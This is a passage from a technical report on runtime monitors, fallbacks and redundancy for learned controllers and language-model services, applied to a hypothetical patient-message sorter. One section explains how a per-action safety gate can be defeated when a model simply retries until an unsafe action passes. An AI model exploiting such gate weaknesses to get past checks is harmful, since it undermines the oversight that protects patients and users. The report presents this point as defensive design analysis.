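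They tested the method on a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its path, and the relevant condition was how sharply the path bends. The robot has more than one fallback, and the monitor allows an action if any of them could recover from it. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. The method depends on knowing the current conditions, so if a car's system misclassified a wet road as dry, it would use the wrong set.

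### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two working examples. In both, the neural network ran in one part of a computer, and the monitor and fallback ran in another part that the network could not interfere with.

The first system balanced a pendulum upright on a motor-driven arm. Its monitor combined the angles and speeds into an index that was 0 when the pendulum was upright and still and 1 at the edge of the estimated set of recoverable states. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked the index and checked whether the network had delivered a fresh command. After a hard push, it switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum.

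However, the monitor checked only the current state, and Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was well inside the true one. The omission caused no trouble in their experiments, but it makes the pendulum's safety depend on a margin that they checked by sampling and did not prove.

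The second system was a small rover that drove along a corridor. The researchers did not have equations for every hazard it might meet, so they used distance zones. As an obstacle came closer, the fallback limited the rover to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, and the zones slowed the rover enough for it to finish the course.

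The side zones were deliberately small, because larger ones would have kept stopping the rover in a corridor only two metres wide. Nesti and colleagues considered them large enough because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. That part of the safety argument depends on the untrusted component, and it would no longer hold if the network could command higher speeds.

### Fallbacks that stop too often

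A fallback that stops in every uncertain case can make a system too frustrating to use. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design for cars, adds a safety layer that uses conventional geometry to detect obstacles and brakes the car to a halt if the model has missed one. The layer has no information about lanes, so it also stops the car for some obstacles in the next lane.

In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the safety layer can use the model's lane detection. Safety standards normally forbid this, because a safety layer should not depend on outputs that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable if the borrowed function is independent of the one that the safety layer guards. A layer that guards obstacle detection can use lane detection, but not an earlier processing step that feeds obstacle detection, because a fault in that step could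 disable both obstacle detection and the safety layer.

They ran each design ten times in a simulator with a model that failed to see the obstacle:

| Result | Model alone | Perception Simplex | Safety layer with lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
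| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

No car completed the route with an obstacle in its own lane, partly because each run ended when the car stopped. In a separate test, the safety layer sent the obstacle's location to the planning software so that it could try to find another route before the car braked. The cars completed 29 of 39 runs in that test.

The tests assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. The last assumption matters most, because a safety layer with wrong lane information can dismiss an obstacle directly ahead. Bansal and colleagues accept that their design is riskier than Perception Simplex if lane and obstacle detection fail together. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the lane fault alone leads to an unsafe action, *f*₂ the same chance for the missed obstacle, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer.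 The risk rises from *f*₁ to:

*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

With invented values of 0.2, 1 and 0.5, the figure rises from 20% to 60%, compared with 100% without a safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if neither uses the other's output. Such functions can still use the same camera, so low sun could cause both to fail.

### Fallbacks that cannot recover

A monitor can also miss faults because it checks too few things. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied commands that are safe at the time but make the journey fail later, for example by skipping a required checkpoint or using too much fuel. They put such faults into 108 simulated drives. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of them, and 44% of the drives succeeded, the same as with no monitor.

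Their own monitor also predicted whether the car could still complete its journey, and the success rate rose to 73%. When the monitor predicted only one step ahead, 52% of drives succeeded and the fallback acted about 17 times per drive. With four steps, 72% succeeded and the fallback acted about five times, but the monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands in drives without faults. Predicting six or eight steps ahead barely increased success further.

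The fallback activated in all 30 drives that still failed, but it was not enough. It could only slow the car and keep it in its lane, which does not help a car reach a missed checkpoint in dense traffic. Detection was late or missing in only nine of the 30. Tsai and Hariri had given their monitor limits for the model's commands but had not worked out which states this fallback could recover from.

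The message sorter could have the same weakness, because handing over to nurses doesn't help if they already have more messages than they can read.

### Does the safety argument survive a new model?

A safety argument based on one model's behaviour goes out of date when the supplier replaces that model. Simplex is meant to avoid this by basing the argument only on the fallback and the *gate* (the monitor and switch), so that engineers can replace the model without redoing the argument.

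Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that a widely used kind of gate breaks this promise. Such a gate tests each proposed action separately and has, say, a 5% chance of passing an unsafe one. A model whose proposal fails can simply make another. If every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through in *k* attempts is:

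1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

That is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. Ordinary retrying can defeat the gate even if the model isn't trying to. Retrying adds no risk if the gate makes the same error every time, but engineers usually can't count on that. A new model that retries more often can therefore make the system more dangerous even if the gate is unchanged. The sorter would have this problem if it kept asking for another label until one passed.

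The remedy is to limit the chance that the gate's whole set of permitted actions contains *any* unsafe one. The number of attempts then makes no difference, because every action the model could get through is already in the set. Wan and colleagues prove that a gate must meet this condition if its limit on unsafe actions is to hold for every possible model. They add further requirements:

- The model has no way to act except through the gate.
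- The gate never skips a check because the model reports high confidence.
- The fallback is safe whenever the gate calls on it, apart from a small known risk.

They also recommend that the gate apply fixed rules, so that the only statistical uncertainty is about the state of the system.

In the braking example, suppose the sensor puts the obstacle 32 metres away and could be wrong by up to 3 metres. The gate should permit only actions that are safe at 29 metres. Keeping a steady speed until the next check needs 28.5 metres, so the gate permits it. Full acceleration needs 29.5 metres, so the gate blocks it, however often the model outputs it. The 3-metre margin has to hold for the whole drive, because with ten checks a second, even a 0.1% chance of a larger error at each check would produce about 36 such errors an hour.

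No gate can get round a lack of information. Let *a* be the chance that a gate permits an action when it is unsafe, and *b* the chance that it refuses the same action when it is safe. Let *d* measure how different the two situations look to the gate, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Wan and colleagues prove that:

*a* + *b* + *d* ≥ 1

Suppose patients with heart attacks and patients with indigestion sometimes write almost the same message, so that *d* is 0.1. A gate that passes the label "routine" for at most 5% of heart attack cases must refuse it for at least 85% of indigestion cases. A follow-up question to the patient might help distinguish the two. If it doesn't, the service needs a response that is safe in both cases, such as having a nurse open either message within 30 minutes, which the unread-message alarm is there to ensure.

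Gates for software usually have less information on which to base a decision than gates for cars, because no equation gives the consequences of a wrong label. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. The gate can enforce its procedure strictly, but the judgement of whether a change is a mistake is still probabilistic.

The requirement on the fallback is the hardest for the health service to meet. In Wan and colleagues' analysis, a worse model makes the system less useful but no less safe, which assumes that the fallback can always take over. If the nurses can read 40 messages an hour alongside their other work, and the gate refuses half of a new model's labels, they will receive 50 messages an hour and fall behind. The safety argument still holds after a model change only if the nurses can handle every refusal. Before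 adopting a new model, the service should at least measure how many of its labels the gate refuses.

### People as the fallback

Cars provide the best measurements of how people take over from automation. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. They measured danger by the *time to collision*, which is the gap to the car in front divided by how fast that gap is closing.

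In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one in front when the driver took over. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the takeover. These closing conflicts typically took about two seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted more than five.

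These figures show that the danger often keeps growing after a person takes control, so engineers must extend their calculation past the moment of handover. They do not show that the drivers made matters worse, because brakes take time to work, the car in front may have kept slowing, and nobody knows what the automation would have done.

The drivers were also responsible for watching the road throughout, and in about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, they acted before the system disengaged. People who have to respond to a request can take much longer. Wang and Zhou cite an earlier study by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers in non-urgent conditions took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Replacing the 0.3 seconds in the braking example with these delays gives stopping distances from 51 to 408 metres. A car that may need to stop within 50 metres therefore needs an automatic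 fallback.

People also have little reason to keep watching a system that rarely fails. A meta-analysis of 129 studies, also cited by Wang and Zhou, found that takeover time depends partly on what else the driver is doing. The people who take over from a more reliable model could therefore be less prepared. Nurses who have not sorted messages by hand for a year may have forgotten the procedure or miss the alert while treating a patient. Sorting a small share of the inbox by hand every week would keep them in practice and show how fast they work.

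Nurses who read 40 messages an hour fall behind by 60 messages an hour when the model stops, however attentive they are. The table assumes that they start immediately and read messages in order of arrival. The last column uses the hazard rate that Basu and colleagues found.

| Length of outage | Unread messages | Wait for the newest, if the model stays off | Hazardous messages among the unread |
|---|---|---|---|
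| 20 minutes | 20 | 30 minutes | about 2 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 1.5 hours | about 5 |
| 2 hours | 120 | 3 hours | about 10 |

The sorter's recoverable set ends at a queue of 20 messages, since a patient who joins a longer one will wait more than half an hour. Asking new patients to telephone works like the car's brakes, and it also takes effect after a delay. If the online form takes three minutes to change, five more messages arrive while the nurses read two, so staff must act when the queue reaches 17.

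In practice they may have to act immediately. With the timings in the previous section, up to 10.5 minutes can pass before the nurses start, and by then 17 or 18 messages are waiting. The unread-message alarm would sound too late to replace this rule. Even if the nurses started at once, it would first sound about 33 minutes into the outage, when 33 messages would be waiting and the newest would be delayed by 50 minutes. Changing the form also moves some of the work to other staff, because someone has to answer the patients who telephone.

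The service can also calculate how many people it needs. If staff read *c* messages an hour, (100 − *c*)*T* are unread after *T* hours. To keep the wait within half an hour, that number must not exceed *c*/2, which gives:

*c* ≥ 100*T* / (*T* + 0.5)

For a two-hour outage, the staff need to read at least 80 messages an hour. The nurses can read half of them, so the staff who normally read the urgent and routine queues would have to read the rest.

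### Returning to the model

A system that returns to its model at the first sign of improvement may switch back and forth many times, which control engineers call *chattering*. Nesti and colleagues prevented this with *hysteresis*, the use of separate thresholds for leaving the model and returning to it. The pendulum's monitor switched to the simple controller when the index reached 1, and back to the network only when the index fell below 0.1.

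Another method is to keep the fallback in control for a fixed minimum time. Jäger and colleagues consider this needlessly cautious for their robot, which returns to the learned controller as soon as it is well inside a small region where they have proved that the fallback is stable. During recovery, the robot can switch to another fallback only if that one has a shorter worst-case recovery time, so it cannot alternate between fallbacks endlessly.

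The health service cannot check its supplier's condition as directly as a robot can measure its position. It has only the heartbeat, which a half-working system can pass by luck. If such a system answers half of its heartbeats at random, the chance of three successes in a row is one in eight, and the chance of ten is about one in 1,000. At one heartbeat a minute, waiting for ten takes ten minutes, during which the nurses' queue grows by another ten messages. The delay and the longer queue are reasonable if they avoid repeated handovers, provided the form is already sending new patients to the telephone.

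Who should authorise the return depends on why the system switched. On the rover, the speed limits in the outer zones lifted automatically, but after a full stop a human operator had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. In the health service, the sorter could likewise return by itself after a short loss of connection, once the heartbeats succeed. After a period of wrong labels, a named clinician should compare a sample of new labels with the messages before the sorter returns, because a heartbeat is little evidence that the labels are correct.

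That clinician needs to know what went wrong, because someone who sees only a "resume" button can do little more than delay the restart. Zheng and colleagues recommend telling operators why the system intervened and which assumption failed. They also list the handover between people and machines among the problems that still need research.

The messages that arrived during the outage still need attention after the model returns. If the nurses continue reading 40 an hour without its help, a backlog of 120 will take them another three hours. The model can label all 120 within minutes, which helps staff find the likely emergencies. Staff should let it move messages forward in the queue but not back, because even those it labels routine may have waited for hours.

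## Adding redundancy and calculating what it gains

The nurses take over sorting only after the model has stopped. The health service could also add redundancy that works alongside the model, such as a second copy of it or another company's model reading the same messages. The gain depends mainly on how often both models get the same message wrong, and language models do this far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

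### Kinds of redundancy

| Second means | Example | Faults it covers | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | The same model on a server in another city | Loss of a server, its power or its network link | Wrong labels, faulty instructions, a message that crashes the program |
| Different design | Another company's model, or a program that follows written rules | Mistakes peculiar to one design | Mistakes that both designs make, perhaps on a vaguely worded message |
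| Different data or sensor | A check of the patient's age and prescriptions | Cases where the message itself gives no sign of danger | A wrong definition of "urgent" that both follow |

Identical copies protect well against hardware faults because machines in different places rarely wear out at the same time. Suppose each of two servers is down for 1% of the service's 2,500 opening hours a year, or 25 hours. If they fail independently, they are down together for only 15 minutes a year. Control 8.14 of ISO/IEC 27001 addresses this kind of redundancy.

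Identical copies share the same design faults. For this reason, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns against assuming that duplication will work as well for software as it has for hardware. Experience with digital controls in nuclear plants supports the warning. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, report that software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern in these controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

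A second means can wait on *standby* or run in *parallel* with the first. A standby is cheaper, but it isn't used when the first model gives a wrong label with high confidence. In parallel, both models label every message, so the service pays twice but can compare the labels each time. It also needs a rule for when they differ.

### The air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, had two copies of the program that processes flight plans. On 28 August 2023 it lost both within about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

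1. The primary copy looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace and found the code DVL, which in that part of the route meant Deauville in France.
2. It checked that DVL was in the airline's original plan. It was, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
3. The flight therefore seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The primary copy treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, so that nothing false would reach the controllers.
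4. The secondary copy took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

The two copies had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software. NATS and the manufacturer told the inquiry that the secondary copy was mainly meant to cover hardware and connection faults. The program had processed more than 15 million plans without this combination of circumstances occurring, so its long record of success had not revealed the problem.

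The system failed safe in the sense that controllers received no false data and nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure. But staff typing in plans by hand could process about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 for the program on a busy day. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

The system that supplied the plans made recovery harder. It removed a plan from its queue only after the program had finished processing it, so it sent the same plan again each time engineers reconnected the program. The cycle lasted about four hours, until the manufacturer's engineers worked out that the plan had to be moved to another queue.

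The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have stopped the secondary copy from receiving data that had already shut down the primary. NATS had reasons for not simply skipping a bad plan, since the program could not tell whether one plan or many were affected, and later messages can amend earlier ones. Patients' messages mostly stand alone, so the health service can follow a simpler rule: a message that crashes one copy of the sorter stays in the nurse queue, and no other copy receives it.

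NATS uses different software designs in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the inquiry that the main obstacle to doing the same elsewhere was the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second design. That obstacle is smaller with language models, because a customer can rent a second one within minutes. The customer can also calculate the benefit of adding it.

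### When either model can flag a message

Suppose two models label every message, and the service treats a message as urgent if either of them flags it. Each model misses a fraction *p* of urgent messages, say 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss a given urgent message with probability *p*², or 1 in 10,000.

To allow for shared errors, engineers assume that a share *b* of each model's misses are common to both. The combined miss rate is then roughly:

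((1 − *b*)*p*)² + *bp*

| Share of misses in common (*b*) | Urgent messages that both models miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even a small overlap removes most of the gain. When *b* is 0.1, the term *bp* accounts for more than 90% of the remaining misses. A third model would shrink only the other term, so the miss rate would improve from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000. Adding more models with the same shared errors could not lower it below that. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a formula of the same form, in which every model fails on certain questions and the models err independently on the rest.

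Testing is a slow way to find out whether *b* is zero. To show with 95% confidence that two models together miss fewer than 1 urgent message in 10,000, the service would need about 30,000 urgent messages without a joint miss. At 82 per opening day, that would take almost a year and a half. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for life-critical software, which needs far lower failure rates.

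A second model also adds false alarms. If each model wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the other messages, and does so independently, the two together flag:

2*f* − *f*²

Suppose 80 of the day's 1,000 messages are urgent and each model wrongly flags 5% of the other 920. One model produces 46 false alarms a day and two produce about 90, so more than half of the messages in the urgent queue would not be urgent. If the models share half of their false alarms, the total is about 68. Shared false alarms add less work because the nurses deal with each message only once.

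### Majority votes

With three models, the service can follow the majority. The vote is wrong if exactly two models are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three are, which has probability *p*³. Together these give:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 1 in 100, this comes to about 1 in 3,400, again assuming independent errors. The table compares the rules. Its middle column assumes that all the models share a tenth of their misses, and its last column assumes independent false alarms.

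| Rule for calling a message urgent | Misses, if independent | Misses, with a tenth in common | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model flags it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 46 |
| Either of two flags it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 90 |
| At least two of three flag it | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 | 7 |
| Both of two flag it | 1 in 50 | 1 in 53 | 2 |

On these figures, a vote looks attractive because it misses only slightly more than the either-of-two rule and produces far fewer false alarms. Much of that advantage also depends on the models making their errors independently. If the three models shared half of their false alarms, the vote would produce about 25 false alarms a day.

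A majority vote helps only if each model is right more often than not. GPT-5.5 missed 68% of the hazards in Basu and colleagues' study. Three independent models with that miss rate would miss 76% by majority vote, which is worse than one model alone. If any one of the three were enough to raise the alarm, they would miss 31%.

The formula also assumes a yes-or-no question. With three queues, the three models can each give a different label. There is then no majority, and the message should stay with the nurses.

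### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers relied on differently designed programs long before language models. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their results differed by too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs' results differed. Comparing two programs catches errors that only one of them makes, but if both make the same error, their results match and the safety response isn't triggered.

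*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports how often independently written programs fail together. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they ran all 27 on a million more.

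The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer left out one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either fault. About half of the faults they found affected two or more programs, and the shared faults they had examined by then involved students from both universities.

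Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one small problem and concluded only that different designs may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that they are useless.

The paper's own figures also support using different designs. On average, a single program failed about 700 of the million tests, while a pair of programs failed together on about 13. This was about 36 times as many joint failures as expected if the programs failed independently, but 54 times fewer failures than a single program had. In the earlier formula, *b* was only about 0.02.

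### Shared errors in language models

Language models seem to have much more in common than those students did. Chen measured how strongly errors were correlated between pairs of 15 current models, on a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance and 1 means identical errors. The average was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Models from the same company were slightly more alike than models from different companies. For two models with the same miss rate *p* and an error correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss is:

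*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If Chen's correlations held for two sorters that each miss 1 urgent message in 100, the pair would miss about 1 in 215 to 1 in 260, which is close to the row for *b* = 0.5 in the earlier table. The correlations come from exam questions that the models got wrong more than 1% of the time, so they are only a rough guide to message sorting.

How often models choose the *same* wrong answer affects a majority vote. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined a set of multiple-choice results from 71 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. Some overlap is expected because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But the overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. In *Do Large Language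 Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Voting has worked badly as a result. On the Colombian questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In Chen's tests, weaker models outvoted a stronger one, so a vote of three models was on average less accurate than its best member, by 2 percentage points on the easier mixture and 10 on the harder test.

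Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, found much the same with 200 radiology questions. Their four groups of three models did better than the average model in the study but, taken together, slightly worse than the best member of each group. On about 6% of questions, all three members chose the same wrong answer. A service that calls a clinician only when the labels differ would not call one in those cases.

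Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a modern counterpart of Knight and Leveson's experiment in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using programs that 12 language models wrote for 224 problems. On average, a program passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, and a vote among five programs raised this to 91%. The gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, that share fell to 24%.

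On ordinary tests, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. The share rose to 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, so shared failures were more common on the unusual inputs for which people want redundancy. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

These studies conflict on whether better models will help. In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, but in Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The studies used different tasks and measures, so neither result establishes whether better models would help with patients' messages.

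### Choosing models that fail differently

A second model is still worth adding when its errors correlate with the first model's, but the correlation makes the choice of model important. Chen compared votes among different models of similar accuracy with votes among repeated answers from the single best model. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between the repeated answers. With three votes each, the different models were more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. Wind and colleagues likewise found that asking one model the same question repeatedly, usually 20 times, changed average results by less than a percentage point.

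The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their designs differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for better evidence. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs. When two answers share many patterns, the compressed pair takes up little more space than one compressed answer.

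The study then measured shared failures on ten other sets of tests, using a scale on which 0 is the level expected by chance. The average was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar, a fall of 48%. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not separate pairs that shared more failures from pairs that shared fewer. A buyer can use the method to draw up a shortlist cheaply, but even the most different pairs shared more failures than expected by chance, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a working system safer.

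The service can measure what it needs directly. Under the either-of-two rule, the combined miss rate is:

*p* × P(second model misses | first model missed)

So the service should collect urgent messages that the first model missed and count how many the second one catches. If the first model misses 1 in 100, the service will collect 30 such messages in about 37 working days. If the second model catches 15 of those 30, its true catch rate on such messages is probably between 31% and 69%. That estimate is imprecise but much better than assuming the two models miss messages independently. If the first model had a miss rate like GPT-5.5's, the service would collect more than 50 such messages in a single day.

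For three or more models, pairwise figures do not determine how often all of them fail together. Chen proves that two groups can have identical error rates and pairwise correlations, yet differ in how often this happens. The service would have to count those joint failures directly. On one set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models that Chen tested failed on the same 17, so no vote or choice among their answers could have corrected those failures.

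Multiple-choice questions can hide failures that all models share. On each of 130 science questions, at least one of the 52 models tested chose the right answer, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, every model failed the same 10. With only a few options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. Sorting messages into three queues is also a multiple-choice task, and a lucky guess by one of many models would not help staff who have no way to know which model to believe.

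Different data may help more than a different model. When Wind and colleagues gave models a short explanation written by clinicians for each question, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and errors that could seriously harm a patient fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so these figures are an upper limit on what good information could achieve. When software retrieved reference material instead, the serious errors fell only to 9.6%. For the message sorter, the extra data might be the patient's record, which could show that someone complaining of indigestion has had a heart attack before.

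### When a simple check is worth more than another model

A weak check can be more useful than a strong second model if it is less likely to miss the same messages as the first model. Suppose the first model misses 1 urgent message in 100. A second model finds 99% of all urgent messages but only half of those the first model missed. A simple rule finds 60% of all urgent messages and also 60% of those the first model missed. The service then misses 1 urgent message in 200 with the second model and 1 in 250 with the rule.

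A simple rule, such as a list of keywords, can miss the same messages as a model, because unusual wording can get past both. The best protection comes from a check that does not depend on how the patient writes, such as the unread-message alarm. A second language model reads the same words as the first and, as Grosvenor and colleagues warn, often shares its blind spots.

Simplicity brings a mathematical advantage as well. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied systems that combine a complex part, which certainly contains faults, with a part so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain none. Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs, because an input that is hard for one may be hard for the other. But Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand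 (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain that they can use:

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex part fails) × P(simple part is imperfect)

The formula assumes the worst case, in which a simple part with a design fault fails every time the complex part does. If the model misses 1 urgent message in 100, and engineers are 95% sure that the alarm has no design fault, both will miss at most 1 urgent message in 2,000. That is better than adding a second model that shares a tenth of the first model's errors, and the engineers did not have to estimate how much the errors of the model and the alarm overlap.

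The 95% is a judgement, however, and must rest on analysis of the whole program. The apparent simplicity of a task is not enough to justify it, since Knight and Leveson's students made mistakes in handling three points on a line. The figure also covers only design faults. The alarm's server can still break down, and an identical copy on another machine is a good remedy for that.

Car engineers use simple checks in the same way. The safety layer that Bansal and colleagues describe finds obstacles with *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light. It is guaranteed to detect obstacles above a minimum height, which increases with distance. It cannot tell a pedestrian from a parked motorcycle, but the car has to stop for either.

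A simple check is therefore the better choice when engineers can define the dangerous condition exactly and detect it without the model's help. For example, the alarm can detect that nobody has opened a message for 20 minutes and ensure that someone reads it within half an hour. But it cannot tell which messages are urgent, so it cannot pick out the patient who needs an ambulance in five minutes. A second model may be worth adding for that patient, provided it catches enough of the first one's misses and the nurses can handle the extra false alarms.

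## Backup for hosted models and software agents

When a hosted model stops responding, settings in the customer's software determine how long the software waits, whether it retries and what it uses instead. Software agents, which carry out actions as well as produce text, need further protection because an outage can interrupt them partway through a task.

### One message during an outage

Suppose the supplier's model goes down just before a patient's message arrives. The message is already in the nurse queue, marked unsorted, and the sorter could handle it like this:

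1. It sends the message to the model and waits up to 30 seconds for a label.
2. If none arrives, it pauses for up to 2 seconds and tries again, then pauses for up to 4 seconds and tries a third time.
3. After the third failure, at most 96 seconds after the message arrived, it tries an alternate model from another company for up to 30 seconds.
4. If that fails too, a written rule moves the message to the urgent queue if it contains a phrase such as "can't breathe". Otherwise the message stays with the nurses.

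The whole sequence takes just over two minutes, and a message may wait up to 30 minutes. A nurse can open the message at any point, and a label that arrives after that should not move the message.

The growing pauses between retries are called *exponential backoff*, and their random part is called *jitter*. If the first pause lasts at most *b* seconds, the pause before retry *n* is a random time between 0 and *b* × 2ⁿ⁻¹, usually capped at some maximum. Without jitter, programs that fail at the same time also retry at the same time. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes 100 AI agents that all retried at the same fixed interval after a brief error. They hit the provider's rate limit each time, and 25% of the requests failed permanently.

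Amazon's engineers choose a timeout by first deciding what share of healthy requests they are willing to cut off, according to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* in the Amazon Builders' Library. If that share is 0.1%, they set the timeout at the response time that 99.9% of requests meet, and allow extra for slow internet connections.

Default timeouts can be far too long for a clinic. OpenAI's Python software kit retries a failed request twice by default and allows 600 seconds for each wait for more data (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Cancellation Is Not Enough*). If the server accepts each request but sends nothing back, the three attempts take 30 minutes. The health service therefore has to set its own time limit on each whole attempt.

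A *circuit breaker* stops all calls to a service after repeated errors. If the sorter's breaker is set to trip after six failures in a row, it trips about 100 seconds into an outage on a normal day. Later messages then go straight to the alternate model, and the heartbeats show when the main model is working again. Engineers call a tripped breaker "open", which is confusing because an open breaker blocks requests, whereas a check that fails open lets them through.

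Amazon's engineers are wary of circuit breakers because breakers are hard to test and can lengthen recovery. They prefer to give each program an allowance of retries that refills at a fixed rate. This protects the supplier, but each new message would still wait for at least one timeout. A breaker suits the sorter better because it avoids that wait, though the service can use both.

Some errors do not justify a retry. A wrong password will fail every time, but a server error or a "too many requests" reply may clear after a pause.

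### How retries can prolong an outage

Retries work well when failures are rare or brief, but they add to the load on a server that is already overloaded. The load multiplies when several layers of software retry separately. In Amazon's example, a request passes through five layers that each try three times, so a failing database receives 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load. The sorter's code, a gateway and the supplier's software development kit could turn one message into 27 requests if each tried three times, so only one of them should retry.

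Zhang and Wang measured the effect of overload on a server running a language model with 7 billion parameters. They sent it requests at 2.7 times its capacity for 107 seconds, then reduced the rate to 0.6 times its capacity. The surge left a backlog of about 182 seconds' work, but the clients stopped waiting after 120 seconds.

Normal service returned within nine minutes with retries off. When clients could retry up to three times, no request sent in the 12 minutes after the surge received a complete answer within the 14 minutes allowed. Clients sent each request four times, which raised the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity. The server was running at nearly full speed, but it was producing answers for clients that had already stopped waiting.

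Cancelling work that nobody was waiting for raised the share of answered requests only to between 13% and 38% across three models when used alone. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service, but on the first model it left nearly half of the requests from the surge unanswered. Attaching each retry to the answer already in progress delivered answers to all the surge requests, though a third to half were late. After a smaller surge of 1.5 times capacity, every model recovered despite the retries. These tests used artificial prompts and one type of chip, so the exact limits will differ elsewhere.

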